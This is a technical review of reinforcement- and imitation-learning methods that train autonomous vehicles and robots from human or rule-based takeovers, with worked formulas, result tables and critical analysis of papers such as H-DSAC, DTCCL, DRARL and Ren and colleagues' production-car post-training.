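| Method | Total driving | Driving by the person | Collisions per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 1 h 23 min | 25 min | 0.6 |
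| HG-DAgger | 1 h 23 min | 58 min | 1.1 |
| SAC | 27 h 47 min | 0 | 7.9 |
| Human driver | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 23 min | 0.5 |

In a simulator, SAC may require less human effort because nobody has to be there. On a real road, someone has to watch throughout, so total training time matters more than the number of human steps. The choice there is between less than an hour and a half of supervision and more than a day.

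SAC had 7,940 collisions during training, about 250 times H-DSAC's 32, because it trained for 20 times as many steps and collided about 12 times as often per step. Over its 50,000 training steps, H-DSAC had only about nine more collisions than a person driving all of those steps.

This comparison may understate how well HG-DAgger can perform. According to *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, HG-DAgger started from 30,000 steps of prerecorded human driving. If the 34,900 human steps include these, fewer than 5,000 were corrections of the policy's own mistakes, the most useful data for this method.

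The same paper tested what a policy can gain after the person leaves. A copy of the human-guided policy continued to learn for another 950,000 steps from a conventional reward. At each step, the software compared the values of both policies' actions and used the new policy only if it was probably better:

probability that the new action is better = Φ(difference in mean / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new action has a mean of 10, the old one a mean of 8, and both a σ of 1, the probability is 92%. With a required confidence of 95%, the car would stay with the human-guided policy. If both σ values fell to 0.5, the probability would be 99.8% and the new policy would drive. Here the distribution does influence what the car does.

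The success rate rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and collisions per test drive fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But the additional training amounted to more than 26 hours of driving and caused about 140 more collisions, so this stage could not be done the same way on a real road.

### The road run, stage by stage

On the campus roads, a supervising driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. After correcting the vehicle, the driver handed control back and the drive continued, whereas any takeover ended the Twizy's attempt. The times in the table are calculated from the stated rate of ten steps per second.

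| Step | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | First 17 min | Nearly random driving with frequent takeovers |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | Up to 1 h 7 min | Fewer takeovers; the vehicle drove straight, but its speed fluctuated |
| About 50,000 | 1 h 23 min | More pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles; takeovers rose sharply |
| 60,000 | 1 h 40 min | Takeovers fell again |
| 80,000 | 2 h 13 min | The vehicle completed the route without a takeover |
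| 100,000 | 2 h 47 min | Training ended |

Li and colleagues give the total training time as "approximately two hours", but 100,000 steps at ten per second take nearly 2.8 hours. Two hours is closer to the time the vehicle needed before it could drive the route alone.

The rise in takeovers near step 50,000 is the most informative part of the run. For the first 80 minutes, the vehicle mostly learned to follow a lane and control its speed. Those skills weren't enough when other road users became more common, and the driver had to keep stepping in for roughly another 50 minutes. Because a takeover rate depends on the traffic as much as on the policy, quieter roads may partly explain the later fall, but the team gives no traffic counts to check this.

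After training, the vehicle drove the whole training route again. It turned left while avoiding a pedestrian, stopped for another who was crossing, and took a sharp bend. On a second route it had not trained on, it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

These are harder situations than the Twizy or the sidewalk robots faced. But for the second route, Li and colleagues describe three successful moments and give no success rate or number of drives. Three scenes on the same campus don't support their conclusion that the vehicle generalises strongly.

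### What the road run did not measure

Li and colleagues report a single training run on the road. A second run from new random parameters might have taken one hour or five. They tried no other method on the road. The simulator results suggest that PVP would have done about as well. A policy cloned from two hours of skilled driving on the same route might also have learned to drive it, since it would have faced only one route instead of many random scenes.

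The paper reports that H-DSAC learned on real roads with "low safety costs", but it gives no count of collisions or near misses there. It also omits the vehicle's speed, the length of the routes and the share of the road driving that the person did. Without these, readers cannot calculate a takeover rate per kilometre to compare with the rates for Wayve's cars.

Any safety during such training comes from the driver. Peng and colleagues prove a bound that makes this explicit. On average, the share of steps with an unwanted action is at most

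κ + ε × ψ

where κ is the share of steps in which the policy does something wrong and the person lets it pass, ε is the error rate of the person's own driving, and ψ is the share of steps that the person drives. If κ is one in 10,000, ε is one in 1,000 and ψ is 30%, the bound is 0.0004, or 40 unwanted actions in 100,000 steps. If ψ then drops to 5% and κ stays the same, the bound is 15, and 10 of those are missed takeovers. As the policy gets better, the result depends more and more on whether the person is still paying attention.

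An unnecessary takeover produces a wrong label, while no label is recorded when the driver misses a takeover. For example, if the Tianjin driver took over to let an ambulance through while the vehicle was steering correctly, H-DSAC would label the correct steering −1. A few such labels may be harmless among thousands of good ones. The Tianjin team describes nothing like Wayve's undo task. PVP assumes that the person always demonstrates good actions, which Peng and colleagues name as a limitation.

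### Seven minutes with smaller robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied a method related to PVP to two small robots, a four-wheeled delivery vehicle and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Unlike the Tianjin road run, their experiments included a comparison method and a fixed number of test trials.

Their method, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's labels and zero-reward rule. It also trains the policy directly to copy every action the person takes during a takeover. Hug-DRL copied the person's action only where its critic rated it higher than the policy's. In a simulator, where a trained network stood in for the person, the policy needed less help with PVP4Real than with PVP.

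The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people who sometimes stepped into its path. Its input was the raw colour and depth images from the last five frames, which covered one second, so the network could in principle detect how things were moving. In a second task, both robots learned to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. Their only input was the position and size of a box that other software had drawn around the person in the camera image.

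Training took 2,000 steps at five per second, or about seven minutes of supervision. Each run finished within 15 minutes, including hardware and computing delays. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving. The table gives the share of 20 trials that succeeded.

| Test | PVP4Real | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no obstacles | 100% | 25% |
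| Corridor, fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor, person walking nearby | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor, person appears suddenly | 100% | 60% |
| Delivery robot follows a person who stops suddenly | 85% | 45% |
| Four-legged robot follows a person who stops suddenly | 100% | 80% |
| Four-legged robot follows a person who turns sharply | 100% | 0% |

The cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall, which skilled drivers avoid, or stopped with nothing in its way. With PVP4Real, the person could correct the robot whenever this happened during training.

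Neither method's training included the sharp turn. The cloned policy lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way. Peng and colleagues think PVP4Real coped because the person had already helped the robot recover at other times when it was losing track.

This comparison is fairer than LaND's, where behavioural cloning copied the robot's own poor driving, because here cloning trained on at least as much human driving as PVP4Real did. But 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and Peng and colleagues don't report how much the results vary when training is repeated from scratch. The robot also failed to get past a fixed obstacle in three of 20 trials, which in a corridor means a bump or a wait.

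PVP4Real's corridor policy needed one fiftieth as many steps as the Tianjin road run, even though it had to learn from raw images. Much of the difference is probably because the corridor task was simpler. A corridor has walls on both sides and no junctions, and a small robot can stop almost anywhere without endangering anyone. The Tianjin vehicle had to learn to control its speed, turn, follow route instructions and respond to several kinds of road user.

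## Buses that retrain after a disengagement

The Tianjin driver repeatedly corrected one vehicle on the same campus roads. A vehicle in regular service gets far fewer corrections. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km per disengagement in the United States. At 200 km a day, a bus would need almost eight months to drive that far, and its next failure might be nothing like the last one.

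The driving software therefore has to learn from a single example. It may memorise the recording and fail again when a cyclist arrives half a second later than in the recording. It may also learn to handle the recorded situation but drive worse elsewhere, because the same network parameters control its behaviour everywhere. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*.

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), short for disengagement-triggered contrastive continual learning, proposes a method for retraining autonomous buses after a disengagement. The team is from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the vehicle maker Dongfeng. A bus drives a fixed route, so engineers can prepare its maps and perception software for that route. Many of the remaining disengagements come from the planner, the software that chooses the bus's path. They cluster at places such as busy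 merges and left turns across oncoming traffic. Even a single failure there is worth fixing because the bus returns to the same place on every trip.

### One red light, from takeover to update

The planner first learns to imitate human drivers from about a million samples of urban driving in nuPlan, a public dataset. After each disengagement, DTCCL continues to train it by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

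In one of the paper's cases, the perception software recognised a red light, but the planner still produced a path straight ahead and the safety driver took over. The bus's software saves a takeover when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed immediately by 20 consecutive frames of manual driving, so a brief touch of the controls doesn't count.

Once enough cases have accumulated, the bus uploads its sensor recordings, its own movements and the driver's actions. The pre-trained planner then drives each scene again in simulation. A case joins the training set only if the planner consistently fails, because if it succeeds, the driver probably had another reason to take over. Yang and colleagues kept 756 cases this way.

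The software then creates several variants of each case. It varies the moments before the takeover, because the planner made its mistake then and because the driver's emergency manoeuvre may distort what follows. Some variants slightly change the bus's position, heading or speed, as long as it can still avoid a collision, stay on the road and respect limits on acceleration and turning. Others remove road users who hardly affect the bus, such as a pedestrian walking away from the junction, but keep the vehicle in front.

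To create unsafe variants, the software may put a slow vehicle in the bus's path, delete the vehicle ahead or other road users that the bus has to respond to, or push the bus so far off course that it would hit something. These variants are easier to think of as scenes that call for a different response, since not all of them would be dangerous on a real road. Deleting the vehicle ahead, for example, gives the bus more room.

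An encoder inside the planner turns each scene into a list of numbers. Contrastive learning adjusts the encoder so that the original scene resembles its safe variant more than its unsafe one. For each such group of three scenes, training reduces

loss = −ln[e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ))]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the original and the safe variant, s₋ is the similarity between the original and the unsafe variant, and τ is a constant. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₊/τ) gives a simpler form:

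loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋)/τ))

The two similarities affect the loss only through the difference between them. With τ = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the loss is 1.31 if the unsafe variant has a similarity of 0.6 and the safe one 0.5. The loss falls to 0.31 if those values are swapped, and to 0.0003 if the safe variant has a similarity of 0.9 and the unsafe one 0.1. The encoder can therefore lower the loss only by responding to whatever distinguishes the two variants.

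None of these variants changes the colour of the traffic light. For this case, the useful contrast may have come from pushing the bus past the stop line, or the planner may simply have learned from the driver's stop. The planner copies the driver's correction in the original scene and in the safe variants, while the unsafe variants serve only for comparison. The complete update minimises

w₁ × copying error + w₂ × contrastive loss + w₃ × change from the current planner

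The last term discourages changes that the correction doesn't need.

Before the new planner goes back to the buses, it has to pass tests on ordinary driving and on past disengagements. If it fails, the buses keep the old planner and continue to collect cases. In the red-light scene, the updated planner stopped before the junction. Yang and colleagues describe the updates as working "without human supervision", but that applies only to the retraining, since a safety driver still has to notice that the bus is about to run the light.

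### What the 48.6% refers to

Yang and colleagues report that DTCCL improved planning performance by 48.6%, but they give two different baselines. In the abstract, the figure is the gain over direct retraining, which copies the drivers' corrections without variants or contrastive learning. In the results section, it is the gain over the pre-trained planner. The scores in their table don't match either description.

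| Planner | Overall score | Scenarios without a collision | Time-to-collision score | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 44.56 | 94.6% | 42.9 | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| Direct retraining | 51.53 | 94.5% | 60.0 | 60.9 | 44.5 |
| Retraining with safe variants | 51.23 | 94.1% | 60.7 | 61.0 | 37.7 |
| DTCCL | 69.66 | 96.5% | 85.7 | 58.7 | 75.4 |

DTCCL scores 69.66, which is 35% higher than direct retraining (51.53) and 56% higher than the pre-trained planner (44.56). The score combines safety, comfort and progress, using the nuPlan benchmark's weights.

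The team ran these tests in its own closed-loop simulator, not on real buses. It used more than 2,500 scenarios from past disengagements on bus routes that the paper doesn't name.

Most of the gain came from the bus keeping more time between itself and a possible collision and getting further along its route, so it didn't become safer merely by standing still. The share of scenarios with a collision fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, or from about 135 to 88 in 2,500. These were difficult scenes, but a planner that still collides this often in them clearly needs a safety driver.

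Retraining with safe variants alone was no better than direct retraining, although Yang and colleagues call that version the second best. The comparison introduces the contrastive loss and the unsafe variants at the same time, so the improvement must come from one or both of them.

The comparison with the pre-trained planner also favours any new version. If that planner was driving the buses, the test consists of scenes it had already handled badly. A new planner that was no better overall but failed in different places would still score higher. The 35% gain over direct retraining is therefore the more meaningful figure.

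Yang and colleagues require a test on ordinary routes before an update goes back to the buses, to check whether retraining has made the planner worse at driving it could already handle. They report no results from this test. They also don't state whether the 756 training cases are among the 2,500 test scenarios.

### Practising a failure in simulation

Members of the same Tsinghua group had already tried to learn from single disengagements with reinforcement learning. The simplest approach is to replay the recording in a simulator until the policy gets it right, but in a pure replay the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than it did on the road, the vehicle behind may drive into it. The policy can also learn to squeeze past a cyclist by relying on the cyclist crossing at the same instant in every replay.

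Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, first had the other road users follow their recorded movements, then switched them to models that react to the car. The switch has to preserve whatever caused the disengagement but vary the scene enough that the policy can't memorise it. They tested the method on disengagements from a vehicle on open roads and report that the policy learned to handle the recorded case and similar ones.

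DRARL (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning) chooses the switch by looking for the cause of the takeover. Suppose a cyclist approaching a junction seems about to give way but speeds up at second 2, and the driver takes over at second 4. A prediction model, trained on the traffic the policy encountered in training, generates 1,000 possible positions for the cyclist one second ahead. The software fits a smooth probability distribution to those positions and compares the cyclist's actual position with it.

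If the probability of that position is below 0.01%, the software treats the behaviour as new to the policy. It takes the earliest such moment in the recording, here second 2, as the start of the cause and the takeover as its end. 1,000 samples are very few for estimating a probability this small, so the result depends heavily on how the software smooths the distribution.

In some training episodes, the cyclist follows the recording only until second 2, and a reactive model then controls the cyclist. In others, the cyclist follows the recording until second 4 and so always speeds up. The policy has to practise the emergency, but it also encounters cyclists who give way, which discourages it from stopping for every cyclist. It learns from a reward for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions. DRARL uses the takeover only to find the event and does not train on the driver's correction.

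Zhou and colleagues, who include researchers from the ride-hailing company Didi, started from 2,843 disengagements of test vehicles in Beijing and Guangzhou. They reconstructed 100 cases of each of two types in the CARLA simulator, trained on about 5% of them, and tested on all of them.

| Training method | Crossing cyclist or pedestrian: passed / collided / stuck | Vehicle cutting in: passed / collided / stuck |
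|---|---|---|
| Pure replay of the recording | 55% / 45% / 0% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| Switch at a random moment | 49% / 12% / 39% | 50% / 35% / 15% |
| DRARL | 82% / 0% / 18% | 81% / 6% / 13% |

DRARL passed the most tests of both types, but the car still got stuck in more than one in ten. Zhou and colleagues also tried starting the practice at the moment of the takeover, but this brought almost no improvement because it was then too late to correct the original mistake.

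### Takeovers that should not change the planner

DRARL discards a case if no road user behaved unusually before the takeover. To test this filter, Zhou and colleagues gave it 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as a casual takeover. The filter correctly discarded 92.5% of them, and 99.7% when the researchers counted only road users within 20 metres.

No driver had taken over in those frames, so the test doesn't show how well the filter recognises real casual takeovers. The 20-metre limit might also exclude real causes. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, and a careful driver often has to respond to something further away.

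A second test covered perception failures. The researchers placed rubbish on the road. The policy's perception missed it, but a separate planner detected it and stopped the car, as an attentive driver would. The filter discarded 94.7% of 600 such frames, which is correct because retraining a planner can't make the perception software detect an obstacle.

But DRARL's filter can discard real planning errors. If the bus planner runs a red light while everyone around it behaves normally, DRARL would classify the takeover as casual and discard the case. DTCCL would keep it, because the planner fails again when it faces the same scene in simulation. However, DTCCL loses any planning error that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

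### Letting the learned policy act only when it is probably better

None of these methods guarantees that retraining makes a vehicle drive better. A reinforcement learning policy doesn't always improve when it trains on more data, as Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. Their method, DCARL, aims to ensure that each round of training improves the car's driving or at least leaves it no worse.

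The idea builds on Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, who combined a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy acted only if the rule-based policy seemed to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy was high. The comparison at the centre of this approach can be written as follows:

use the learned action if P(Q_L > Q_B) ≥ c; otherwise use the baseline action

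Q_L and Q_B are the true values of the learned and baseline actions, and c is the required confidence. The true values are unknown, so the software estimates them from experience. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2021 method did this using the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the basic form of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the number of results.

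Suppose the learned action has an average return of m_L over n_L independent drives, with a standard deviation of σ_L, and the baseline has the corresponding m_B, n_B and σ_B. The theorem then gives approximately

P(Q_L > Q_B) = Φ((m_L − m_B) / √(σ_L²/n_L + σ_B²/n_B))

This has the same form as the Tianjin team's rule for switching between policies, except that it divides each variance by the number of drives. In the table, the baseline has an average return of 7 over 400 drives, and the learned action has an average return of 8. Both standard deviations are 4.

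| Drives with the learned action | Probability that it is better | Action used at c = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Baseline |
| 4 | 69% | Baseline |
| 25 | 89% | Baseline |
| 49 | 95% | Learned |
| 100 | 99% | Learned |

The learned action looked better from the start but needed about 49 drives to qualify. Requiring that much evidence protects the vehicle's existing skills, but a failure that has occurred only once would never provide enough. Simulated variants could supply more drives, but they aren't independent observations of real traffic. If the simulated cyclists all brake too readily, a thousand variants will repeat that error and increase the software's confidence in it.

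Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage. The abstract gives no distance, traffic conditions or takeover rate for the vehicle.

The headline of Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* overstates the researchers' guarantee, which is only that the car will do no worse than its own default policy. If that policy runs a red light, the car may too.

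### Keeping earlier corrections

DCARL protects earlier skills by keeping a default policy to fall back on. Other methods update the network itself but limit how much an update can degrade those skills. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four main families of such methods.

| Approach | How it protects earlier skills | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Penalises changes to the network's parameters | A strong penalty also blocks new learning |
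| Distillation | Trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs | May preserve old mistakes |
| Replay | Mixes earlier examples into each update | Someone has to store and choose the examples |
| Parameter isolation | Reserves or adds parameters for new skills | The network may keep growing |

The survey *Advancing autonomy through lifelong learning* lists progressive neural networks as a form of model expansion. These networks add new parameters for each task and leave the old ones unchanged. This works well for a few clearly separate tasks, but a bus fleet may collect hundreds of small, overlapping corrections.

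A single parameter is enough to show the trade-off in regularisation. Suppose its value θ is 0 in the current planner and the correction requires 1. Training minimises

(θ − 1)² + λθ²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the planner learns the whole correction and has no protection. With λ = 1 it learns half, and with λ = 9 only a tenth. DTCCL's penalty for changing the current planner involves the same choice, but Yang and colleagues don't report the weight they used. Their definition of the training data also includes the original human driving, which would add a form of replay.

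Gong and colleagues use replay in their own method, R²LPL, which lets a planner learn from its mistakes in simulation, without human takeovers. The planner chooses among a fixed set of possible paths. After a bad drive, the software returns to earlier moments and looks for a path in that set that would have avoided the problem. If it finds one, it uses that path as a training target. Otherwise, it discards the moment, which would teach the planner nothing useful. For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h one metre from the parked van can no longer avoid it, but three seconds earlier it could have done so by steering left.

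Each update combines the new corrections with earlier ones, because an updated planner gets into different situations and makes different mistakes. A planner that has just learned not to stop too early might start stopping too late, then switch back after the next update. Training on both corrections makes it learn a stopping distance that suits both cases.

Gong and colleagues report that R²LPL raised a planner of moderate quality to state-of-the-art results on nuPlan's simulated driving tests within a few rounds, especially on a set of difficult scenes. But a planner's average score can rise even if it loses some earlier corrections. Checking for such losses requires retesting the old cases after each update, as benchmarks for forgetting are designed to do.

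### Corrections that suit only one driver

A bus should stop at a red light whoever supervises it, but a takeover in a private car may express the driver's personal preference. Gong and colleagues include human-guided learning of personalised driving decisions among existing approaches to continual learning. *Online Policy Adaptation for Personalized Lane-Keeping via Driver Intervention Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to steering, with a lane-keeping policy that adapts online through reinforcement learning guided by the driver's interventions.

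Takeovers during automated driving are more direct evidence of what a person wants from the system than recordings of their manual driving. Schwager and colleagues point out in their Porsche study that researchers have not established that people want an automated car to drive the way they do. Someone who takes bends quickly may prefer a slower speed as a passenger.

Schwager and colleagues also cite earlier findings that drivers most often intervene at specific locations when they are not following another car. Their function therefore stores speed profiles for particular stretches of road and updates them after each intervention. This also limits forgetting, because a correction for one bend doesn't change the speed at another, as it could in a neural network that controls the whole drive.

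Personal corrections can't simply go into a shared fleet model. If one driver likes to keep 30 cm to the left of the lane's middle and another 30 cm to the right, a model trained to copy both equally would drive in the middle, and both drivers would keep correcting it. A personalised system needs these takeovers, but a filter like DRARL's would probably discard them because nobody else on the road did anything unusual.

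## Training production cars on drivers' takeovers

Production cars can supply thousands of takeovers, but some come too late and others have nothing to do with a driving error. Ren and colleagues from Nanyang Technological University and partner organisations, including the Chinese carmaker Changan, designed their method for such imperfect data. They used 11,162 takeover segments from production cars supervised by drivers or safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

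According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), post-training aims to improve closed-loop driving rather than to match recordings more closely.

### Why the drivers took over

Navigation problems, such as not following an instruction to turn right, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers. Another 33.5% concerned lane changes, and 22.3% concerned obstacles, such as a street cleaner who entered the car's path. The remaining 8.4% involved braking, traffic lights and other issues.

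More than two thirds of the takeovers were therefore about the route or the lane. Missing a turn is a clear mistake even if nobody is in danger. Lane changes are harder to judge, because one driver may want to change lanes 300 metres before an exit and another only 100.

The cars run an end-to-end model with about 140 million parameters. Ten times a second, it takes in data from seven cameras and a laser scanner and proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds. Another part of the network rates the paths, and the car follows the start of the highest-rated one until the next plan is ready.

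### How copying a driver can go wrong

The simplest way to use the logs is to train the model to reproduce the path the car took in the six seconds after each recorded moment. For moments after a takeover, that path shows human driving. For moments shortly before a takeover, it also includes the mistake that prompted the driver to step in.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a parked van blocks its path 60 metres ahead. The car keeps its speed and course until the driver brakes after 3 seconds. By then it has covered 41.7 metres and is 18.3 metres from the van. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², it would need 19.3 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake harder than that. The path recorded from the start contains three seconds of driving toward the van followed by emergency braking, and a model that copies it learns to do both.

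An unnecessary takeover causes a different problem. If the car was about to pass the van with enough room and a nervous driver braked anyway, copying the driver teaches the model to stop behind parked vans. The log looks similar whether or not the takeover was necessary, since it shows a driver braking near a van either way.

DRARL deals with this by looking for the cause of each takeover and discarding those without one. Ren and colleagues instead give a second network many possible paths for each moment and train it to choose among them.

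### Moving the correction earlier

Some of these paths come from moving the driver's correction forward in time by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The software cuts that much time from the start of the recorded path and moves the rest back to the car's current position:

shifted position after s seconds = recorded position after (s + shift) seconds − recorded position after (shift) seconds

The log continues beyond the six-second window, so the software can fill the end of the shifted path with real driving. At 50 km/h, each half-second shift starts the correction 6.9 metres closer to the car and further from the van.

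| Shift | Correction starts at | Distance covered by then | Distance left to the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 s | 41.7 m | 18.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 34.7 m | 25.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 32.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 39.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 46.1 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 53.1 m |

The manoeuvre starts earlier but is otherwise unchanged. If the driver braked at 8 m/s², the car stopped in 12.1 metres, about 6 metres short of the van. If braking starts 1.5 seconds earlier, the car would brake just as hard and stop 27 metres short, although it would have room to brake gently.

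For steering, a shift can be dangerous. Suppose the driver swerved around the van and returned to the lane 75 metres from the starting point. A 1.5-second shift makes the path return to the lane after 54 metres, just short of the van. Some shifted paths left the drivable area in two of the four cases Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp.

The software rejects a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees. This test would not reject the swerve into the van, so each path also needs a separate check that it suits the scene.

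### Choosing among 134 paths

Making a correction earlier doesn't help if the correction was unnecessary, so the candidates also include the model's own 32 plans and three random variants of each. A variant multiplies the plan's forward and sideways distances by random factors, most of them between 0.7 and 1.3. For example, factors of 0.8 and 1.2 turn a plan that goes 80 metres forward and 3 metres left into one that goes 64 metres forward and 3.6 metres left. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, there are 32 × 4 + 5 + 1 = 134 candidates for each moment.

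A scoring network rates how desirable each candidate is in its scene. In training, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to the path the car took. Moments in the last six seconds before a takeover count only a tenth as much for this, because the path the car took may include a mistake. For those moments, training also reduces

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of the recorded path − average score of the alternatives))

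where the average gives extra weight to high scores. The loss is 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above the average and 0.13 if it scores 2 points below. The network therefore learns to be suspicious of what happened just before a takeover, but nobody has to specify which alternative was better.

The logs don't show whether a six-second plan would have failed if the car had followed it to the end, because the car follows each plan for only a tenth of a second before the model replaces it.

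The method treats the recorded path before every takeover as suspect, without checking whether the driver had a good reason to take over. If the driver braked needlessly, the recorded path includes that braking, and one of the model's own plans can still score highest.

The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training batches, this happened at 34% of the eligible moments.

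The driving model then trains on these targets. At each moment, training finds which of the model's 32 paths is closest to the target, moves that path closer and raises its rating. It changes only the parts of the model that propose and rate paths. The scoring network does not run in the car.

The method is offline preference learning followed by distillation, in which a model learns from targets that another network helped choose. It isn't online reinforcement learning, because the model never tries actions during training or receives rewards for their consequences.

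Ren and colleagues also tested a version closer to RL, in which the driving model changed its plans directly to raise their scores. This version did worse than distillation, probably because the model began to produce paths unlike those the scoring network had trained on, making the scores less reliable.

### Fewer failures in difficult scenes

For the closed-loop test, the team reconstructed scenes from takeover logs it had kept out of training. It used Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs. Software can then render what the car's cameras and laser scanner would register from a slightly different position. The test covered 587 valid scenes. The scene counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

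| Type of scene | Scenes | Before post-training | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
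| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Failures fell from 171 to 145 with direct imitation and to 108 with the new method. If the scenes are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two retrained models about one time in a hundred.

The model trained by direct imitation failed in five more cut-ins and one more obstacle pass than the original model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but imitation clearly didn't help in these scenes, although it helped a great deal with left turns. Imitating late corrections may be especially harmful in cut-ins because there is little time to react. The team doesn't test that explanation.

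The drivers' corrections contributed more than the scoring alone. The success rate was 73.42% when the network could choose only among the model's own unaltered plans, and 75.13% when fixed rules chose the targets.

With only the half-second shift, the model succeeded in 75.25% of scenes, and with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, in 75.93%. Adding the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised this much more, to 81.48%, perhaps because drivers were often that late. But Ren and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the training, so some of this jump could be random variation.

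Without the six-second window and the margin of 0.1, the software replaced 78% of eligible targets, and the success rate fell by two percentage points.

### What the closed-loop test leaves out

The other vehicles in this test don't react to the car, as in the pure replays that DRARL was meant to improve on. In a cut-in, for example, the other driver won't abandon the manoeuvre. Some failures and successes may therefore be artefacts of the replay.

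The scenes are also deliberately difficult, so the 81.60% figure doesn't describe ordinary driving. The team reports no road trial of the retrained model. It also reports no closed-loop test on routine trips, which could show whether the model had become worse on them.

The checks Ren and colleagues list cover whether the model produced a valid path and whether the car hit another road user, an obstacle or a kerb. A car that missed its turn without hitting anything could pass these checks, even though navigation was the most common reason for a takeover.

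Even the original model got through 71% of these scenes, although each came from a log in which a driver had taken over. Some of those drivers probably took over as a precaution or out of preference, and some mistakes probably did not recur in the simulator, but the test can't distinguish these cases.

### When a program takes over

Most researchers don't have access to a carmaker's logs. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let a rule-based program take over from a learned driving model in the CARLA simulator. The program receives exact information about the road and every other road user, which the learned model has to work out from camera images.

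The program takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the model's. It then drives for two seconds. The model first learns to copy these corrections, mixed with its original training data, as in DAgger. It then learns that each action of the program was better than the action it would have chosen itself. This second step uses a form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse actions without a separate reward. With the team's settings, the loss for each pair is

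loss = ln(1 + e^(0.1 − 0.1 × ln(p/q))) − ln(1 + e^0.1)

where p is the probability the model gives to the program's action and q is the probability of its own favourite. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the loss is about 0.1. It reaches zero when p equals q, so training stops once the program's action is the model's first choice.

According to Liu and colleagues, copying alone raises the probability of good actions but does little to suppress bad ones. DPO alone also improved the driving score only slightly, because the model had not yet learned how to handle these situations. Using both worked better than using either alone.

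*Learning from Mistakes: Post-Training for Driving VLA with Takeover Data* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses late corrections differently. Its method, TakeVLA, trains a vision-language-action model, which puts its decision into words before it plans a path. The same rule-based program takes over, this time for 2.5 seconds. Nobody has demonstrated better driving for the second before the takeover, so the training data for that second contains only a sentence about what to do, such as an instruction to stop because of an approaching collision. The model had already learned to match its driving to its words, so training it to produce a better sentence can also improve its driving.

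TakeVLA also uses reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation of each takeover scene, the model tries eight responses. Each response loses points for its distance from the program's path and 30 points for every step in which the car overlaps another road user. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the responses that scored above the average of the eight. This lets the model find responses that the program didn't demonstrate, although the distance penalty keeps them close to its path.

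*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used human drivers to correct its model in simulation. When the model crashed or got stuck, the software replayed the scene to a driver wearing a virtual-reality headset, who took over. In one scene, a pedestrian ran out from behind roadside plants. The model had accelerated because the road looked clear, whereas the driver slowed down as soon as the plants blocked the view. Such a correction is useful because it starts before the danger is visible. Drivers who watch a replay of a failure may also be more alert than on an ordinary journey.

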